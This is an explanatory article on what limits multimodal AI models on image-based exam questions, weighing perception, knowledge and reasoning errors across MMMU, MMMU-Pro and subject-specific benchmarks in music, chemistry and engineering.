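# Knowledge, perception or reasoning: what limits multimodal AI models, and why chain-of-thought helps some subjects more than others

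## What a question about an image requires

A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, and sometimes video, as well as text. Researchers test these models with exam questions that include a picture, such as a circuit diagram, an X-ray or a page of sheet music. A model may answer wrongly because it misread the picture, lacked a fact that the picture does not contain, or drew the wrong conclusion despite having everything it needed. Researchers disagree about which cause accounts for most of the errors. They also disagree about how much, and in which subjects, models benefit from writing out their reasoning before answering.

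An elementary music theory question is enough to separate knowledge, perception and reasoning. A treble staff with no key signature has one note on the bottom line, followed by another in the third space. What is the interval between them?

The answer is a minor sixth. To get there, the model has to see where the two notes sit and know that in treble clef the bottom line is E and the third space is C. It has to count the distance between them. E, F, G, A, B and C are six letter names, and the steps between them are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 semitones, eight in all (a semitone is the smallest step on a piano keyboard). It also has to know that eight semitones across six letter names is called a minor sixth. The model needs both counts, because nine semitones across six letter names would be a major sixth, and eight semitones across five letter names, from E up to B sharp, would be an augmented fifth,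 which sounds the same as a minor sixth on a piano.

The meaning of a clef and the names of intervals are specialised conventions, which are rules of notation or naming that a discipline sets by agreement. Someone who had never learned them could not work them out by looking harder at the staff or thinking longer about it.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose the model places the upper note in the second space instead of the third. It then reads the notes as E and A, counts five semitones over four letter names, and answers "perfect fourth". The reasoning is correct for those notes, but the model has made a perception error, a failure to extract what the image shows.

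Or suppose the model places both notes correctly and recognises the clef sign, but applies the rule for bass clef, where the bottom line is G and the third space is E. G up to E spans nine semitones and six letter names, so it answers "major sixth". This is a knowledge error, a failure to supply a fact, term or convention that the image and question do not contain.

Or the model reads E and C, recalls all the rules, and writes down 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1, but adds them up to nine instead of eight and again answers "major sixth". This is a reasoning error, a wrong inference or calculation from correctly read and recalled material.

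The clef mistake and the adding mistake lead to the same wrong answer, so a grader who sees only "major sixth" cannot tell which one the model made. A reply like this, with no written steps before it, is a direct answer. Chain-of-thought (CoT) is the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer because it was prompted or trained to. These steps can show the grader where the mistake happened, such as a G where an E should be. They are imperfect evidence, because the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer.

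Writing the steps can also change the answer. The CoT gain is accuracy with chain-of-thought minus accuracy with direct answers, in percentage points. On the college-level image questions in *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 42.7% right with direct answers and 55.0% with chain-of-thought, a gain of 12.3 points. The gain varies a good deal between disciplines. It is harder to measure for reasoning models, which their developers trained to produce long chains of thought by default. On the *MMMU Pro* leaderboard (2026) run by the evaluation company Vals AI, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.95% with its thinking mode on and 81.10% with it off. That difference is not a CoT gain, because the prompt told the model to think step by step in both runs.

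For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) had expert annotators name the root cause of each of 150 wrong answers by GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time. Neither perception, knowledge nor reasoning accounted for much more than a third of the errors. In one example from the appendix, GPT-4V was asked to caption a picture of a castle and chose "a moat and crenellations", although the picture does not show whether there is a moat. The annotators called this a perceptual error. Shown *Las Meninas*, GPT-4V correctly named the painting and Velázquez, but said that the work first hung in the Prado Museum. The painting first hung in the study of King Philip IV, so the annotators put the error down to lack of knowledge. In a calculus problem, GPT-4V left out an essential step, which they called a reasoning error.

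Error labels are least certain when a mistake involves both perception and knowledge. One computer science question shows a diagram of a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine, in which a double circle marks an "accept state". GPT-4V identified the double circles but did not interpret them as accept states. Yue and colleagues describe mistakes like this as domain-specific perceptual errors but count them under lack of knowledge, because they consider the missing knowledge the root cause. That seems right, but an annotator using another rule would produce a different tally from the same answers. Some answers also carry two labels, such as a music question in the appendix that counts as both a perceptual error and a lack of knowledge. Annotators also make mistakes. In one design-history case, *MMMU* lists GPT-4V's choice as a perceptual error and prints the same choice as the correct answer.

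### A simple model of the bottleneck

Knowing that all three kinds of error occur does not settle which one holds a model back. The bottleneck is the stage whose repair alone would raise accuracy most. To make that exact, suppose that a model gets through the seeing stage with probability s, the knowing stage with probability k and the reasoning stage with probability r, and that it answers correctly only when it gets through all three. Then

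accuracy = s × k × r

For example, a model with s = 0.8, k = 0.6 and r = 0.9 has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.43. Knowledge limits this model most, because perfect knowledge would raise its accuracy to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while perfect seeing would raise it only to 0.54 and perfect reasoning to 0.48.

In this model, perfecting a stage with success rate p multiplies accuracy by 1/p, so perfecting the weakest stage always helps most. Improving one stage also increases the gain from improving another. Perfect seeing adds 11 points when k is 0.6, but 18 points (from 0.72 to 0.90) when knowledge is perfect. So a vision improvement that adds little accuracy to an AI model with poor knowledge could add much more to a successor with better knowledge.

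The formula rests on two assumptions that don't hold on real exams. One is that the stages are independent, so that a question with a hard picture is no more likely than any other to need an obscure fact. That is doubtful, since experts know where to look in an image. Suppose instead that the failures fall on the same questions, so that the model lacks the necessary fact whenever it misreads the image or would reason badly. Accuracy is then 0.6 instead of 0.43. Perfect knowledge would raise it to 0.8, while perfect perception alone would leave it at 0.6.

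The other assumption is that there are no lucky guesses. On a multiple-choice exam, a model that fails at some stage still picks an option, and with n options a blind pick is right one time in n. The measured score is then the true accuracy plus 1/n of the remainder. The model above would score 57% instead of 43% with four options, and 49% with ten. Real guesses are right more often than blind ones, because the wording of the options often contains clues.

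### MMMU and MMMU-Pro

Much of the argument over bottlenecks draws on the MMMU exam and its successor. MMMU contains about 11,500 college-level questions from 30 subjects in six disciplines (art and design, business, science, health and medicine, humanities and social science, technology and engineering). Yue and colleagues built it to measure perception, knowledge and reasoning together. Over 50 university students gathered questions from textbooks and online sources or wrote new ones. They preferred questions whose answers did not appear right beside them, to reduce the chance that models had seen the pairs in training. The team then removed the roughly 10% it judged very easy. It left out law and linguistics because it could not find enough questions in those subjects that needed an image. About 94% of the questions are multiple-choice. The images are of 30 types, including sheet music,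 with 335 items listed on the project's website.

GPT-4V scored 55.7% on the main test set in 2023. Its smallest margin over chance in any of the 30 subjects was in music, where it scored 38.6% and random guessing would have scored 31.7%.

Some MMMU questions did not test perception, because text-only models could answer them without the picture. Yue and colleagues give the example of a cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, an American farmers' organisation. Asked which group supported the Grange most, Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, answered "Western farmers" from general knowledge.

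MMMU-Pro revises MMMU in three steps to keep models from answering without the image. The team first gave the MMMU questions without images to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped every question that at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times. They then drew 60 questions per subject from the rest, 1,800 in all. Next they raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o proposed the new options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people checked the result in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with no clear link to their images, which left 1,730. Finally, annotators made a second version of every question by photographing or screenshotting it on a display, with varied backgrounds and fonts, so that the model gets the whole question as a single image with no separate text.

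Each step lowered the scores of 2024 models. GPT-4o scored 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, 54.0% with ten, and 49.7% with the question inside the image. The guessing formula predicts about 58% with ten options, so blind guessing explains only part of the 10.7-point drop from four options to ten. Yue and colleagues noticed that models often pick the closest option without working out a definite answer. This may explain part of the rest, since ten options leave more ways to pick wrongly.

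By late 2026 the best models had little room left to improve on MMMU-Pro. In late November, the *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that models answer all 1,730 questions, with ten options and one attempt for each. Vals AI uses the easier four-option format, and Claude Fable 5.1 led its table on 1 September 2026 with 90.64%. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because scores have saturated.

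| Accuracy on MMMU-Pro (%) | Four options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.9 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 64.7 | 54.0 |
| Human experts, lowest to highest (estimate) | 75.4–88.6 | 73.0–85.4 |
| Best model, autumn 2026 | 90.6 | 89 |

The best models thus score above the top estimate for human experts in both formats. The human figures are less reliable than the others because Yue and colleagues recalculated them from experts' answers to the original MMMU instead of giving anyone the new exam. Some of the last tenth probably consists of faulty questions, given errors like the design-history one, so a better model may have little left to gain.

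A model that scores near 90% can still fail at these stages in some subjects, such as music. *MuSP-Bench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and Miao, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had scored 88.84% on Vals AI's table, on 180 questions about classical sheet music. The model answered 51.7% correctly when it got the music as ABC notation, which writes notes as typed letters and numbers, and 27.2% when it got images of the same pages. These questions are much harder than naming one interval, because they concern complete pieces and long excerpts, around ten pages on average, and most are not multiple choice.

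Under the product model, if typed notation makes the seeing stage perfect, then 0.517 is k × r and 0.272 is s × k × r, so s is about 0.53. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 comes out slightly lower, at 0.47 (15.0% with images, 31.7% with ABC). The method fails for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which scored 12.2% with images and 11.7% with text, giving an s above 1. Typed notes did not help it, so its bottleneck on these questions must be something other than the page image. These estimates assume that reading typed notation is equivalent to seeing the page perfectly, which may not be true. Ten pages of ABC are a long text to keep track of, and a model may have had more practice with text. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol missed nearly half the questions when it was given every note as text, and misread images cannot explain those errors.

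## The view that reasoning is the main limit

Some researchers think that reasoning is now the main limit on multimodal models. On this view, the models usually recognize what is in the picture and have the knowledge they need, but draw the wrong conclusion. The main evidence comes from people who read a model's wrong answers and labelled the cause of each.

### The evidence from labelled errors

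In 2023, annotators for *MMMU* examined 150 GPT-4V errors and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to lack of knowledge and 26% to reasoning. In most of the other cases, the model misunderstood the question text or refused to answer. A year later, Yue and colleagues analysed 60 errors that GPT-4o, the successor to GPT-4V, made on MMMU-Pro and classed 46% as reasoning errors. They concluded that the difficulty had moved from seeing accurately to reasoning about what the model saw.

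They also checked whether GPT-4o had made the 60 errors because it misread the text, since they came from the version of the exam in which the whole question is a single image. When asked to transcribe the questions, GPT-4o produced text 92.3% similar to the originals, and prompting it to write out the question before solving it barely changed its score (49.4% without the prompt, 49.7% with it). GPT-4o could evidently read the words and still get the answer wrong. The check covers only text, though, and a model that transcribes a question perfectly may still misread the graph beside it.

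Reasoning errors are also the most common type for several newer models. *MMR-Life* (2026), which tests models with questions about several images of everyday scenes at once, analyzed 140 wrong answers each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It attributed 32% to reasoning, 17% to knowledge and 12% to perception. Another 17% were "abstraction" errors, such as failing to make an association.

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, pooled 18 image benchmarks and removed questions that were faulty, that models could answer without the image, or that nearly every model got right. They then classified the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 27 models they tested. They labelled 41.5% as reasoning failures, 22.8% as perception failures, 17.9% as gaps in knowledge, 10.3% as misunderstandings and 7.5% as calculation errors. A wrong calculation from correct information is also a reasoning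 error, so the total reasoning share is 49%. They do not say how many errors they classified or who classified them.

Scores on MMGist also support this view. Models averaged 60.4% on spatial understanding and 56.4% on diagrams and text in images, but only 22.5% on visual logic, where the best model reached 40.4%.

Some evidence also suggests that reasoning errors become the most common kind as models improve. In *MechReason* (2026), a mechanical engineering test, the most common failure was recognising some of the relevant evidence but connecting it wrongly, at 37% to 45% of errors across the models. The exception was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which misread or misaligned the evidence in 44.9% of its failures. *SciVQR* (2026) examines 100 wrong answers from each of four models on science questions. Standard models such as GPT-4o more often started from a wrong premise, while reasoning models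 such as o4-mini typically got the visual premises right and made mistakes in later steps. *SciVQR* counts both as reasoning errors, which is why reasoning errors dominate for all four models. *MMMU* would have classed a premise misread from the image as a perceptual error.

If reasoning were the main limit, writing out the steps should help most in subjects with long derivations, and it did help GPT-4o most in engineering and science (see "How much chain-of-thought helps in each discipline").

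In *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the most common errors were in perception rather than reasoning. The paper tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on questions about laboratory data such as spectra, gels and microscope images. The most common error label was "limited visual precision", with a median share of 33.4% across the models. Next was "prior knowledge override" at 21.5%, where the model reports what such an image usually shows instead of what this one shows. The paper counts both as failures of perception, although the most common label varied from model to model. The questions often require exact values from a figure, so errors in exact reading are unsurprising. The 28 models included Gemini 3.1 Pro as well as older and newer ones, so the contrast with MMGist probably comes at least partly from the questions and the error categories.

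### How annotators choose a label

Annotators usually have the question, the image, the correct answer and the model's response. In MMMU, only 18% of questions also come with a worked explanation, and for the rest the annotators had to rely on their own knowledge of the subject. Annotators look for the statement that led the model to the wrong answer and decide what kind of mistake it is.

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026), a study of multimodal chain-of-thought, gives a typical definition of a visual reasoning error, in which the model perceives the image correctly but fails to reason about it. An annotator therefore has to rule out a misreading before calling something a reasoning error, which is hard when the model writes little about what it saw. If a model misplaces the upper note in the interval question from the last section and writes only "four letter names, so a perfect fourth",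 an annotator could easily take this for a counting mistake. Missing knowledge can also look like bad reasoning, for instance when a model doesn't know the right formula and makes one up. Both confusions inflate the share of errors attributed to reasoning.

Studies can also use the same category name for different kinds of error. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for analysing how AI agents fail, applies the label "reasoning error" to any visible step that is wrong, whether the mistake is factual, mathematical, logical, perceptual or inferential, so a misread graph would count.

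Models are sometimes marked wrong for correct answers because the answer key is wrong. The MMMU annotators attributed only 2% of GPT-4V's errors to faults in the exam. But Yuan and colleagues found defects in 27.8% of the 695 questions in their pool that none of 12 models ever answered correctly. As models improve, they get more of the sound questions right, so defective questions make up a growing share of their remaining errors. An annotator who trusts a wrong answer key will look for a flaw in sound reasoning.

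People disagree about how to label errors even when the questions are sound. In *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of models on Vietnamese legal texts, two raters independently sorted 480 outputs into nine error types. Their agreement was 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

*ERRORRADAR* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from a different test. The test has 2,500 school maths problems with images, each paired with a wrong answer from a real student. Education experts wrote out the steps behind each wrong answer and labelled it as one of five error types. Educators with graduate degrees scored 69.8% on finding the first wrong step and 60.7% on naming the type of error. If trained educators reach 61% on school maths, a difference of a few points between two error types on a college exam means little.

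### Did errors move from perception to reasoning?

The jump from 26% to 46% between MMMU and MMMU-Pro is much larger than a few points, but both figures come from small samples. For a share p in a random sample of n errors, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error for 46% of 60 errors is 12.6 points, so the true share among all of GPT-4o's errors on the exam could plausibly be from 33% to 59%. For 26% of 150 errors the margin is 7 points, which gives a range of 19% to 33%. The difference between the two shares is 20 points, give or take 14, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but it could be as small as 6 points.

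The ranking in the 2023 sample is less secure. Perceptual errors led reasoning errors by 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12, so GPT-4V may have made just as many reasoning errors as perceptual ones. Some later studies used even smaller samples. For *HopChain* (2026), a study on training models with multi-step image questions, annotators labelled only 20 wrong answers per benchmark, so a share of 50% has a margin of error of 22 points.

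A real rise also need not mean that perception had improved while reasoning lagged behind, because the model, the questions and the input format all changed between the studies. GPT-4V got about 44% of the MMMU test questions wrong, and 26% of those errors were in reasoning, which comes to 12% of all questions. GPT-4o got about 50% of MMMU-Pro wrong with the question inside the image, and 46% of those errors were in reasoning, which comes to 23%. Taken at face value, GPT-4o made reasoning errors on twice the share of questions that its weaker predecessor did. GPT-4o was unlikely to be that much worse at reasoning, so the exam itself probably produced much of the change.

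It could plausibly have done so in two ways. One is the longer list of options. Models often settle for the closest option, and a list of ten has more almost-right answers to pick from than a list of four. Picking one of these looks like sloppy reasoning.

The other is the input format. When the question was inside the image, GPT-4o wrote much shorter answers, with proportionally more description and less analysis. Yue and colleagues suggest that processing the image may have distracted it from reasoning at length. If so, the heavier visual load caused some of the reasoning errors counted in the 46%. Labelling the errors that one model makes on both exams, in both formats, would separate these effects.

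### Answers with more than one fault

A wrong answer can contain several mistakes, but most of these studies give it a single label. *HopChain* describes how the steps after an early mistake in a long chain of thought can look coherent even though they rest on something false. An annotator then has to decide whether to label the early mistake or a later one.

The effect of that decision is easy to calculate with the product model from the last section. Suppose a model gets through seeing, knowing and reasoning with probability 0.8 each, independently. It answers 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of questions correctly, and none of its stages is weaker than the others. Of the 49% it gets wrong, about a fifth contain more than one fault. The labels then depend on which fault the annotators choose:

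| Share of wrong answers (%) | Perception | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators label the earliest fault | 41 | 33 | 26 |
| Annotators label the latest fault | 26 | 33 | 41 |

The first row is close to the result for GPT-4V (35, 29 and 26), and the second has a reasoning share close to GPT-4o's 46%. A model with no bottleneck could thus produce either result, so the most common error label need not mark the weakest stage. The comparison doesn't show that the two teams used different rules. Yue and colleagues followed the earlier analysis, which looked for root causes, and root causes tend to come early.

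Studies outside the image exams use different rules for labeling an answer with more than one error. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) has a fixed order of priority that puts missing disciplinary knowledge ahead of faulty logic, so an answer with both counts as a knowledge error. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long data analyses, uses the error type that most directly explains the wrong answer. If the current task contains a new mistake, the label describes that mistake rather than one carried over from earlier.

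Other researchers allow several labels per answer, as in *OmniGAIA* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, audio and tools. On its hard tasks, open-source models misused their tools in about 90% to 96% of cases and reasoned badly in about 80% to 90%. The researchers attribute the overlap to early failures to gather evidence, which carried through into the reasoning. If so, a single-label tally that favoured the later fault would count most of these cases as reasoning errors, although better reasoning alone would have fixed few of them.

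All of this assumes that the written steps show how the model got its answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a way to test that. The researchers insert a wrong step into a model's chain of thought and let the model continue from there. Sometimes the final answer is wrong, and sometimes the model notices the error and recovers. In other cases the model answers correctly without any sign of having noticed the error, so the written step apparently had no influence on the answer. According to the paper's subtitle, task difficulty shapes how much the chain matters.

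If a model can write a wrong step and still answer correctly, a wrong step before a wrong answer may not have caused it. A model might guess "major sixth" from the general look of the staff and then write steps that lead to that answer. An annotator would label an error in those steps, although the model actually failed because it never read the notes.

### Models as annotators

Reading transcripts takes experts a long time, so researchers have started to give the job to models. For *AlphaDiana*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol assigns the labels. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted errors of known types to test how far such labels can be trusted.

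GPT-5 was given image questions from MMMU and four other benchmarks and told to write a plausible solution to each, with exactly one mistake. The mistake was one of four types: visual perception, knowledge, reasoning, or misunderstanding the question. For example, one solution has the correct base (10) and height (6) of a triangle but gives the area as 60 instead of 30. That is a knowledge error, because the solution uses the wrong formula. Twenty experts, six of them professors, then checked 10,000 of these solutions in three rounds. They threw out any that were incoherent or wrongly labelled, or whose error could belong to more than one type. After a further quality check, 1,997 remained.

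Twelve models then had to name the type of error in each solution. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, was right 66.65% of the time, followed by ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro at 64.80% and GPT-5.2 at 64.30%. Random guessing scored 23.45%. A better baseline is to answer "knowledge" every time, which would score 44% because 44% of the planted errors are knowledge errors. Meta's two Llama 4 models scored below that, at about 39%. Gemini 3 Pro's score dropped to 61.39% when the models first had to decide whether a solution contained an error.

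Suppose a labelling model assigns the correct error type two times in three and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three types. If 46% of the errors are reasoning errors, the measured share will be 0.46 × 2/3 + 0.54 × 1/9, or about 37%. If the true share is 10%, the measured share will be about 17%. Every share moves towards 25%, and the gaps between types shrink by almost half.

Labelling errors do more damage when they favour one category. In the maths test that Yan and colleagues built, several weak open-source models labelled over 80% of the errors as calculation errors, when the real share was 36.5%. Anyone who relied on those labels would wrongly conclude that most of the students' mistakes were in arithmetic. GPT-4o, the best model on that test, scored 53.1% on naming the error type, and knowledge errors were the hardest for the models to identify.

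Labelling real errors should be harder than labelling those in MMErroR, because experts removed the ambiguous cases from the benchmark and each solution has only one fault. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that real failures often have more than one. But labelling real errors could also be easier, because the model normally has the correct answer to compare with, which the models in this test did not.

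The scores are also old. Shi and colleagues' project page lists no newer models and still shows an earlier version of the test with 2,013 solutions, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.47%. Models released since then would probably do better. But human experts scored only 76% to 90% on the same test, so they too mislabelled at least a tenth of the errors, which other experts had selected for being clear-cut.

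One response is to treat the labels as observable signs of error rather than root causes, as *AlphaDiana* does. GPT-5.6 Sol may assign a label there only if it can point to the faulty step, because a wrong final answer alone does not show which process failed. Another response is to skip the labels, give the tested model what it was missing and see whether it then answers correctly. The repair tests in "Tests that repair one stage at a time" use this approach.

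## The view that knowledge is the main limit

Organic chemists draw molecules as zigzags of lines, where each corner stands for a carbon atom and the hydrogens attached to the carbons are left out. On the view that knowledge is the main limit, many expert questions depend on specialised terms, symbols or signs like these, which the solver either has learned or hasn't. Missing knowledge was the second most common cause of GPT-4V's errors on MMMU, close behind misperception.

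If this view is right, teaching a model a discipline's conventions should help even if the model sees no better than before. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *MechVQA*. They collected 3,281 mechanical drawings, wrote 20,778 questions about them, and trained a small open model (Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion parameters) on most of the questions. In the first stage they changed only the language part of the model and froze the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers the language part can use. A second stage rewarded correct, well-explained answers. The trained model beat the best closed model by 7.57 points on the held-out questions.

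Poor vision can't have been the small model's only limit. It is less clear whether the model lacked knowledge, because its language part also does the reasoning. Training also taught the model what kind of answer the test accepts. For many of the questions, the answer key is the majority answer from several strong models.

### Which models know the conventions

Small and older models often don't know the conventions for reading symbols. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 13,000 questions about symbols in language, culture, mathematics, physics and chemistry. Many models could read the atom labels in a zigzag formula but ignored the rule that each corner stands for a carbon atom, so they left out carbons and hydrogens or miscounted them. Li and colleagues attribute this partly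 to vision, since the encoders struggle with thin lines and small overlaps. A miscount could therefore come from not knowing the rule or from misreading the drawing.

The best models now apply the rule almost every time. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol 300 drawings of this kind, with no formula or list of atoms. Astra returned a structure with the right number of atoms of each element for 97.0% of the drawings, and Sol did so for 95.3%.

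Engineering drawings show a similar gap between large and small models. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,800 questions about single sheets from real bridge and tunnel projects. The questions ask which object a printed value belongs to, and each wrong option is a specific misreading that can be ruled out from the drawing. Some questions only require looking up a value in a table, while others depend on the datum, the reference level from which an elevation is measured.

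| Accuracy (%) | Table lookups | Datum questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.7 | 94.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.4 | 48.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6 | 23.8 |

Each question has six options, of which one to four are correct, so a random guess is right one time in 56. Qwen3.8-27B scores 27 points lower when it has to work out a datum, and Qwen3.5-9B scores 32 points lower, while GPT-6 Astra scores about one point lower. Vision may account for part of the small models' drop, because a datum question also requires following lines across a crowded sheet.

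GPT-6 Astra did worse when it had to rebuild a drawing as an editable file. Drafters sort the lines of such a file into layers by function, such as reinforcement or outline. Astra could copy a line accurately without identifying its function. It put most lines in the right place, but only 62% of the points it placed correctly were on the right layer, even though Zheng and colleagues had supplied the layer names and the print kept the line weights.

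### Knowing a rule and using it

A model can know a rule when asked about it and still fail to use it. Rajesh, T V and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation Depth Exposes Reasoning Failures in Tool-Augmented Music Analysis*, tested this with five models that accept audio. The models got a written report on a piece of music, like one that analysis software might produce, and had to say whether the piece moves to a major or a minor key. In the main runs they had only the report, so they had nothing to see or hear. The report came in four versions, each leaving more work to the model:

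1. It says that the new key is major.
2. It names the old key and the new one, such as C major and G major.
3. It names the old key and the chord that leads to the new one, such as D7. By convention D7 leads to G, and a piece in C major that moves to G normally moves to G major.
4. It lists only the notes of that chord.

Rajesh and colleagues scored the questions in pairs, one with a major answer and one with a minor answer. A model had to get both right, so guessing scores 25% and always answering "major" scores 0%.

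The three open models scored 100% on the first version, 57% to 81% on the second, 0% to 26% on the third and 0% on the fourth. But when Rajesh and colleagues asked them directly whether a named key was major or minor, all three were right every time. The drop from the first version to the second can't come from a missing convention, since the models knew the only one they needed.

With the third version, some knowledge was missing too. Two of the open models could rarely say which key a chord like D7 leads to. But stating the rule in the prompt didn't help any of the three models, and one model's score fell from 26% to 12%.

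Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, scored only 15% with the third version, although it answered the separate questions about the rule correctly more than 80% of the time. It scored 92% when the prompt included the rule. Its main problem was therefore failing to use the rule without a reminder, though the jump from 15% to 92% alone would suggest that it lacked the rule.

The direct questions can also understate what a model knows, because they required a terse answer. When asked to name the chord that a set of notes spells, no model was right more than 23% of the time. But Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82% with the fourth version, which requires that same step. It reasons internally before it answers, so it may have worked out the chords there even though it could not name them immediately.

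### Chemistry explanations

*ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) separates missing knowledge from misapplied knowledge in questions about images. Each of its 1,180 questions shows a drawing of a molecule or reaction, describes an effect that chemists observed, such as resistance to oxidation, and offers four explanations. Every explanation names a feature that is in the drawing, and the model must pick the one mainly responsible for the effect. The correct answers come from the published papers that reported the effects. Without the drawing, three leading models scored 20.5% to 24.5%, no better than guessing.

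A chemistry professor read three models' reasoning on 600 of the questions and sorted the wrong answers into perception errors, knowledge gaps and attribution errors. In an attribution error, the model detected the relevant features and had the chemical knowledge linking them to the effect, but chose the wrong feature. Three other chemists independently sorted the same answers and agreed on the error type in 96.5% of cases.

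| Model | Wrong answers (of 600) | Perception | Knowledge | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemVLM, a small chemistry model | 410 | 100 | 150 | 160 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 300 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 | 140 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Knowledge gaps fell by 80% from the weakest model to the strongest, but attribution errors fell by only 38%. Missing knowledge was a major problem for the small models and a minor one for GPT-5.4.

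Chen and colleagues checked the labels by giving each model the knowledge it seemed to lack. For every option, they added a short, expert-verified statement of the chemistry linking the feature to the effect, without indicating which effect was strongest. With these statements, GPT-5.4 corrected 70% of its knowledge gaps but only 16% of its attribution errors, and Qwen3-VL-8B corrected 66% and 14%. When GPT-5.4 tried again without them, it corrected 17% and 14%.

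Attribution errors are a type of reasoning error, but some may come from a lack of knowledge that the statements didn't supply. In many of them, GPT-5.4 chose an explanation that is common in chemistry, such as a carbonyl group drawing electrons away, over a rarer one that fitted the molecule better. Chemists learn from experience how much each effect usually matters in a given family of molecules.

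One human expert's results point the same way. He got 94.1% of the questions in his own field right and 42.3% of the rest, while GPT-5.4 scored 70.6% and 84.6% on the same two groups. If choosing between explanations were a general reasoning skill, the expert should have kept more of his advantage outside his field. He decided for himself which questions were outside it, and he may have been more likely to put questions he found hard in that group, so the true difference between his two scores is probably smaller.

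### Circuits, scans and music exams

Studies of circuits mostly find that models recognise the symbols but struggle with later steps. In *CircuitSense* (2025), closed models of the time scored over 85% on recognising components and how they connect, but under 19% on deriving equations from the diagram. In *MMCircuitEval* (2025), most models recalled general knowledge about circuits well, but their accuracy dropped by 1.8% to 5.7% on reasoning questions and by a further 8.9% to 15.1% on calculations. The paper attributes the drop to gaps in models' knowledge of electronic rules and design methods. That is possible, but ordinary mistakes in long calculations would produce the same drop.

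A model can also fail to follow a convention stated in the problem. The problems in *CircuChain* (2026) are text only and state conventions such as which direction of current counts as positive. GPT-5 made no physics errors, but it broke the stated conventions or used the wrong method in 34% of the subtasks. A sign error can reverse the meaning of an answer even when its magnitude is right.

*MedProb* (2026) describes a similar failure on a brain scan. The model correctly explained that fluid looks bright and brain tissue dark in a T2-weighted image, a standard type of MRI scan, and recognised both in the picture. It still answered wrongly. This single example shows only that such errors occur. *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (2026) builds the distinction into its questions about heart traces. A model must first choose the criterion that a diagnosis depends on, then find the evidence for it in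 the signal.

Models seem to have learned terminology early. *Teaching LLMs Music Theory with In-Context Learning and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gave models a music theory exam with the music written as text and teaching material in the prompt. Two of the models answered every question on terminology and history correctly but got no more than 10% on rests and rhythms, whichever text format was used for the music. Rests and rhythms also follow written rules, but those questions require applying the rules to a particular bar.

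### The attribution tree

The strongest quantitative evidence for the knowledge view comes from questions about photographs. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) used questions such as "What area is this insect native to?", which require a model to recognise something and then know a fact about it. They sorted each answer with a fixed series of tests, which they call an attribution tree, rather than by reading transcripts.

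The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL. One set of questions was about plant and animal species, the other about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. They dropped yes/no questions and questions that offered a choice. They then replaced each photograph with a blank white image and removed every question that any of the four models could still answer. This left 2,116 questions about species and 4,863 about the other subjects.

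The tree has four checks.

1. **Does the model recognise the subject?** The model is asked "Is the plant in the image a sweet cherry?", and then the same question three more times, each with the name of another plant picked at random. It has to say yes to the right name and no to the other three. If it fails, the label is "unknown entity".
2. **Did image damage cause the failure?** The photographs were clear, so Vo and colleagues had to create the damage. They took images that the model had recognised and added blur, noise and compression and lowered the resolution, step by step. If the model stopped recognising the subject, the first image on which it failed got the label "visual-evidence failure". They kept as many of these as there were unknown entities.
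3. **Is the answer right?** If the model recognises the subject, it gets the original question, such as "What is the height range of this tree?" A small language model compares its reply with the reference answer, and a correct reply counts as a success.
4. **Does naming the subject help?** If the reply was wrong, the model gets the question again with the name in it ("What is the height range of the sweet cherry?") and the image still attached. If it now answers correctly, the label is "unrecallable fact". If it is still wrong, the label is "unknown fact".

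For example, a model confirmed that a photograph showed a pale tussock moth but said the insect was native to the East Coast of North America, when it is native to Asia and Europe. Because the model had passed the first check, the tree directs the search for the error to the model's factual knowledge rather than its recognition of the moth.

The table gives the range across the four models. It leaves out the damaged images because Vo and colleagues chose how many of those to make.

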